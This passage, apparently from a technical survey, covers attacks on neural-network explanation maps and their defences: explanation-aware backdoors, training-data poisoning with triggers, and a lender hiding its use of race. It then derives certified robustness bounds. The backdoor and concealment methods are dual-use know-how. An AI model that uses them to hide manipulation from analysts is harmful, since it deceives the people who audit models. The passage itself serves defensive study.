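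Besides a plain average of explanation methods, Rieger and Hansen proposed a version that divides each pixel's score by how much the methods disagree about it. This version is difficult to attack because it is awkward to optimise. They sensibly did not count it as a defence, partly because the same difficulty would make its safety hard to evaluate.

### Attackers who change the model

All the attacks so far change only the input. Noppel treats manipulation of the training data, the model and the surrounding system as separate threats.

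One example is an explanation-aware backdoor. The altered model gives correct predictions and normal explanation maps until a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears in the input. It then gives the prediction and map that the attacker chose. An attack on the prediction might otherwise leave traces in the map, such as a bright spot over the trigger, but the backdoor can hide them. Noppel's case studies include an Android malware detector.

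In a composite attack, the attacker first poisons the training data so that a trigger controls the prediction. Once the model is in use, the attacker slightly alters each input to forge its explanation map.

Training on altered inputs doesn't address these threats. The training covers small changes to every pixel, whereas a trigger can be a small patch that changes its pixels by any amount. Adversarial training also uses the labels as given, so if someone has added images with a trigger and a false label to the dataset, the training makes the model give that false label more reliably. And an attacker who can replace the finished model can discard the hardened one.

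Hardening could still help against the second half of a composite attack, because that half is an ordinary change to the input. The trigger would still cause the wrong prediction, but the attacker might be unable to forge a convincing explanation map, and an analyst could then notice the attack.

Averaging several explanation methods is also unlikely to stop an attacker who can change the model's weights. Rieger and Hansen point out that earlier attacks on the weights, unlike attacks on the input, affected every explanation method considered. Their own defence therefore assumes that the attacker can't change the network.

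The attacker may even be the model's owner. For example, a lender might want to hide that its model uses applicants' race. It could add the same term, based on a harmless feature, to every class score, so that this feature dominates every applicant's gradient map. Someone who tests only whether explanations are stable could rate this model above one whose explanations are accurate.

These threats call for other precautions. Noppel discusses checking and cleaning the training data, inspecting the model for tampering and monitoring it in use.

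### Certified bounds

Testing can only show that particular attacks failed. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no change up to a given size can alter the explanation map by more than a stated amount, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Chen, Guo and colleagues published a ranking guarantee of this kind in 2024. The distance it certifies is the gap between two features' scores divided by the fastest rate at which that gap can change nearby.

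For the rippled function $x_1 + 0.05\sin(100\,x_2)$ at $x_2 = 0$, the scores are 1 and 5, so the gap is 4. The first score never changes, and the second changes at a rate of at most 500. The certified distance is therefore $4/500 = 0.008$. The order first reverses at a distance of about 0.0137, so the certified distance is valid but smaller than it could be.

The guarantee is much harder to use for a real network, because it requires finding the largest rate of change in the whole neighbourhood, or at least proving a limit on it. Searching by gradient descent isn't enough, because missing the maximum would invalidate the certificate. In a ReLU network with a crease nearby, the rate has no upper limit, and the certified distance shrinks to zero.

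Close scores also limit what can be certified. If 1,024 pixels had scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the 50th and 51st would be about 0.001 apart, so even with a rate of 1, the certificate for the top 50 would cover a distance of only 0.001. A swap between two nearly equal pixels counts as a failure, even though it hardly matters to a user.

Chen, Guo and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many steps one attack algorithm needs before it can make no further progress. The limit grows with the range of possible gaps between features, which they take as a sign that larger gaps make attacks harder. But the attack could finish much sooner than the limit. Certifying the defence would require a lower limit on the effort that any attack algorithm needs.

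SmoothGrad allows a certificate that requires no knowledge of the network, as long as the map explains a probability $p$. The curvature of the blurred model along any direction is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z^2 - 1)\,p(x+\xi)\big]$$

where $\xi$ is the noise and $z$ is its component along that direction, divided by $\sigma$. Because $p$ is always between 0 and 1, the average is largest when $p$ is 1 wherever $|z| > 1$ and 0 everywhere else. This gives about 0.484, and the opposite arrangement gives $-0.484$. For the exact average over infinitely many noisy copies, it follows that

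$$\|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\| \;\le\; \frac{0.484\,\|\delta\|}{\sigma^2}$$

This holds for any classifier, hardened or not, but the bound is loose. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, an attacker who moves every value by 8/255 takes a step of length 1.74, so the certificate allows the map to change by up to 37. But a similar argument shows that the map's length can't exceed $0.4/\sigma$, or about 2.7, so no two maps can be more than 5.3 apart. The certificate therefore adds nothing at this attack size, and only becomes informative when the attacker is limited to about one brightness step per value.

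More noise would strengthen the certificate, but the map would describe a blurrier version of the model. In practice, software averages a limited number of copies, so a valid certificate has to include a margin for sampling error.
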